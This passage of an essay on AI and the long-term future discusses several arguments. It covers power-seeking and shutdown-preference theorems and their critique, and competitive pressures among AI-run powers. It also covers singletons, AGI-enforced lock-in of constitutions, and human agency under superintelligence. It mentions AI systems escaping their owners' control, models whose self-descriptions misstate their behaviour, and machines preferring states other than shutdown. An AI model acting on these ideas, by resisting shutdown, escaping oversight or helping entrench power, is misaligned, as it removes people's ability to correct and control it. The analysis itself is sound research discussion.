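Thorstad also objects that the results depend on how we count states. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. In the small tree, splitting "the machine stays off" into 20 versions would give 25 endings, and the first step towards those versions would be best in 80 per cent of the rankings. If we can use the theorems to predict how machines will behave, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated machine would see that the versions are much the same, we can't learn much about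 ordinary shutdown by counting states either.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own goals, not on shuffled versions of them. A machine that ranks shutdown first will shut down, even though 600 of the 720 possible rankings put something else first. The argument is worrying only if developers could easily have given the machine one of those other rankings by accident. Whether they could depends on how training works, and developers don't assign goals by shuffling them at random.

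These criticisms are convincing when the theorems are offered as a proof of catastrophe, but they are weaker against the modest claim that agents with different goals will often want the same resources.

Thorstad offers evidence that advanced systems wouldn't pursue a goal regardless of the harm. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But given Blandfort and Pawar's results, a model's description of itself is weak evidence of what it would do.

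### When falling behind is fatal

If many planners want the same money and land, they will compete. Companies today can care about things other than profit, partly because the people running rival companies have consciences too and can't expand their businesses quickly. *The Choice Transition* suggests that AI-run businesses might lack these limits, and that competition would then make it much harder to stay powerful while caring about anything except efficiency and growth.

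Suppose two powers start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other spends part of its income on parks and music, and grows by 8 per cent. The second power's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to 29 per cent after 50 years, 14 per cent after 100 and 1 per cent after 250.

The slower power can foresee all of this without being able to prevent it. It still has the option of spending money on music. But if it wants to keep its share, its choice set contains only the policy its rival follows. Whether that matters depends on what the faster power can do with its lead. If it can't attack, the slower power ends up with a tiny share of the total but is far richer than when it started, and it can go on enjoying its music. If the faster power can conquer anyone who falls behind, only powers that put growth first will survive, whatever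 they originally wanted. (The race to make commitments before one's rivals do adds to the pressure.)

*The Choice Transition* argues that competition probably would not permanently prevent deliberate steering. Even ruthlessly efficient AI systems would probably work for owners who wanted something besides efficiency, and those owners could use their better understanding to negotiate an end to the competition. This might fail if too many systems escaped their owners' control.

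### A world with one dominant actor

Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government, a dictator or an AI system. A singleton has no outside rival to punish it for spending money on music.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, uses the case of an immortal dictator who rules the world to argue against the idea that all surviving civilisations will end up much alike. The dictator wouldn't be subject to evolutionary pressure, so the outcome would depend mainly on what he wanted. He might not do what is morally best, either because he learned what it was and didn't care, or because he avoided moral arguments that might change his mind.

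So a singleton has more freedom than any of the competitors it replaces, though everyone else may have less. It needn't steer the distant future, since it might have no preferences about it. *The Choice Transition* notes that this makes it more plausible that the singleton would slowly give up control.

A reader of that essay doubts that any steering force could shut out competition permanently, because it would also have to control competition inside its own decision-making. Learning seems to require trying variations and keeping the ones that work, which lets blind selection return. A world government has ministries that compete for budgets, and an AI system might have thousands of copies whose methods spread when they succeed. Removing outside rivals therefore isn't enough, though this doesn't show that control is impossible.

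If defending territory is much easier than attacking it, several powers with different values could survive side by side, without a singleton or endless struggle. Forethought thinks defenders might have this advantage in star systems, because the systems are far apart and a defender could put up protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. The power that likes music could then keep its stars indefinitely, however slowly it grew. But earlier periods in which defence had the advantage, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack.

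### Choosing once for everyone later

Lock-in is a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time and rules out alternatives. In *AGI and lock in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make extreme lock-in possible. They think institutions run by AGI could preserve detailed values and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

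Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, recounts how a dominant government could do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI enough power to do so, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
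4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted away from its goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.

He describes other ways people alive at the time could keep control of the future. They might stop ageing, or upload their minds to computers and make copies. If Stalin had been able to do this, he might have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. They might edit their own minds, as a religious zealot might to make himself unable to doubt his faith. Or they might choose the preferences of the beings that come after them, so that no generation would want to rebel and a dictator would hardly need to spy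 on his subjects.

Planners would also face fewer surprises. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but eventually there might be little left to invent. And rulers who could foresee the results of their decisions would be less likely to lose power by mistake.

Most of these mechanisms don't make change impossible for the people in charge. MacAskill counts it as lock-in if the powerful *could* reshape society but never will. In McCarthy's terms, they can but they won't. Their subjects, however, can't change the constitution if the police robots will stop any attempt.

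### How a decade in power could become permanent

A government could achieve lock-in without a plan for the next million years. If it can make itself secure for 10 years, it could use those years to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the stages double in length from an initial ten years, and the government has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If it instead had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each *decade*, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a billion billion. The argument therefore depends on the government facing no greater risk in a stage of about 5,000 years than in its first ten. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but MacAskill's mechanisms are supposed to make it possible.

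Decisions made before superintelligence exists could also persist. MacAskill suggests that if the United States were the first to develop superintelligence and built its constitutional ideals into institutions enforced by AGI, the American founders' decisions would influence the very distant future.

### How likely is lock-in?

MacAskill estimated in 2025 that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose we score futures so that the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 30 points. Losing a third of the variance would reduce it from 900 to 600, and the standard deviation to about 24.5. So even if MacAskill is right, most of our uncertainty about how good the future will be should remain in 2100,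 and the future should still be far from limited to a single path.

Forethought's 2026 paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will begin within ten years at over one in three. It calls lock-in this century "reasonably likely", and at least as likely as extinction. These estimates are judgements that nobody can check against experience, since no institution has ever lasted for a million years.

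A future may also be more or less settled even when a forecaster can give only a probability for it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers someone who gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of flourishing. She might mean that the outcome depends on what people do now. Or she might be 90 per cent sure that humanity is effectively doomed, and fairly sure that if it isn't, it will flourish whatever anyone does. If the second view is right, a planner has much less choice among futures, even though the probability is the same. In Forethought's model, accounting for this possibility makes efforts to help humanity flourish look about half as promising.

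### Keeping the future open

A planner may be tempted to accept lock-in for the sake of safety. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists could use new biological weapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the chance of this from 1 per cent to zero. But the government would be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as civilisation lasted. If surviving without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, so a planner that tried only to prevent extinction would be wrong to accept it.

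Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) collects proposals for delaying irreversible decisions:

- **Preventing autocracy.** Governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single company controls it all.
- **Waiting to claim space.** Countries could agree not to take resources beyond the Earth without international approval. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed it first might outgrow everyone else without firing a shot.
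- **Making commitments temporary.** New laws and institutions could expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements, which made it easier to persuade others to join.
- **Slowing the intelligence explosion.** This would give people more time before many important decisions at once.

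Countries that try to slow down face a Prisoner's Dilemma, since one that keeps going while the others wait might gain a decisive lead. Forethought is somewhat hopeful because the leaders of both the United States and China have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and because each country would probably notice if the other cheated. They would therefore be playing a repeated game, in which cooperation is easier. Another suggestion is to let one country or alliance get far enough ahead that it can slow down without being overtaken. But that concentrates power, which the proposals are partly meant to prevent.

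An expiry date also works only if people are still free to let the law expire. A vote every 20 years doesn't give them that freedom if the government has designed them to approve the law.

Planners need a reason to adopt such measures. As with the company that knew which tape format would win, an agent that is sure of the facts and of its own values gains little by keeping its options open. Forethought particularly recommends temporary commitments on questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and how to divide up space. A planner that foresaw every physical consequence of its actions could still be unsure about those questions, and the danger comes from a planner that is sure of its answers, whether or not it should be.

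### What is left for everyone else

The writer C. S. Lewis saw this danger in any generation that gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased. *The Choice Transition* quotes his claim that "all men who live after it are the patients of that power".

People could also lose their influence without an obvious seizure of power, for example if elections continued but no longer mattered. Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a small group with enough AI labour might bypass checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed.

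In those cases, people lose influence because someone else controls what happens. Being *foreseen* by a superintelligence is a separate matter, and in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Vladimir Nesov argues that it wouldn't take away their choices. The laws of physics carry out everything we do, and compatibilists don't think this stops us from deciding. Nesov says the same of a superintelligence that knows what we will do, or even does it for us. If the levee planner correctly predicts that a resident will vote to move the houses, and carries out her wish before she votes, her preferences still determine what happens.

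That works only if the planner leaves her preferences alone. A pure computer program's code determines what it will compute, but a person's decisions depend on what happens to her, and a superintelligence could influence almost all of that. Nesov therefore considers all the lives she might have led under different influences. He discards those in which someone rewrites her brain or a brilliant swindler misleads her, and keeps others, such as those in which superintelligence doesn't exist. The decisions she would make across the remaining lives show what her legitimate decisions are. This collection of lives doesn't depend on anything the superintelligence actually does to her.

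Nesov concludes that a superintelligence would still need people to work out what they would decide. If it didn't take into account how the resident would decide, it wouldn't be following her decisions, and if it helped her too much, the results would no longer be hers. It could still affect her without regard for her decisions, as an asteroid would, but he doesn't think a great difference in ability makes this inevitable.

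The proposal is ingenious, but it leaves some of the choosing to someone other than the resident. Suppose she votes to move the houses in 70 of 100 acceptable histories and to raise the levee in the other 30. Someone has to decide which of these counts as her decision, and which histories are acceptable. Nesov would mostly leave these questions to the person inside the histories, hoping that her answers settle into a fixed point. But there may be several consistent answers, just as the bank run had three self-consistent forecasts, and whoever selected one would be deciding for her.

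A commenter raised the more practical objection that people might defer to the superintelligence and never develop the skills that free choice requires, such as controlling short-term urges. Nesov replied that he was answering a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary in a world that kept them around. That is a fair description of his argument, but it doesn't answer the objection. We learn from his construction what people would decide in lives where they had to make decisions, but the commenter is worried about people who no longer have to.

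The commenter gives no evidence that this would happen, but it could happen without anyone forcing or deceiving the resident. Suppose she makes a good decision 80 per cent of the time on her own and 95 per cent of the time when she follows the planner's advice. She has good reason to follow it, and if years without practice reduce her own success rate to 60 per cent, she has even more.

A resident can still ignore the planner and vote as she likes, but she can no longer rely on her own judgment to vote well. In that sense she has fewer options, like someone who has forgotten the combination to a safe. A planner that foresaw this could withhold some of its advice so that residents learn to judge for themselves, and accept that they would sometimes choose the wrong flood defences.
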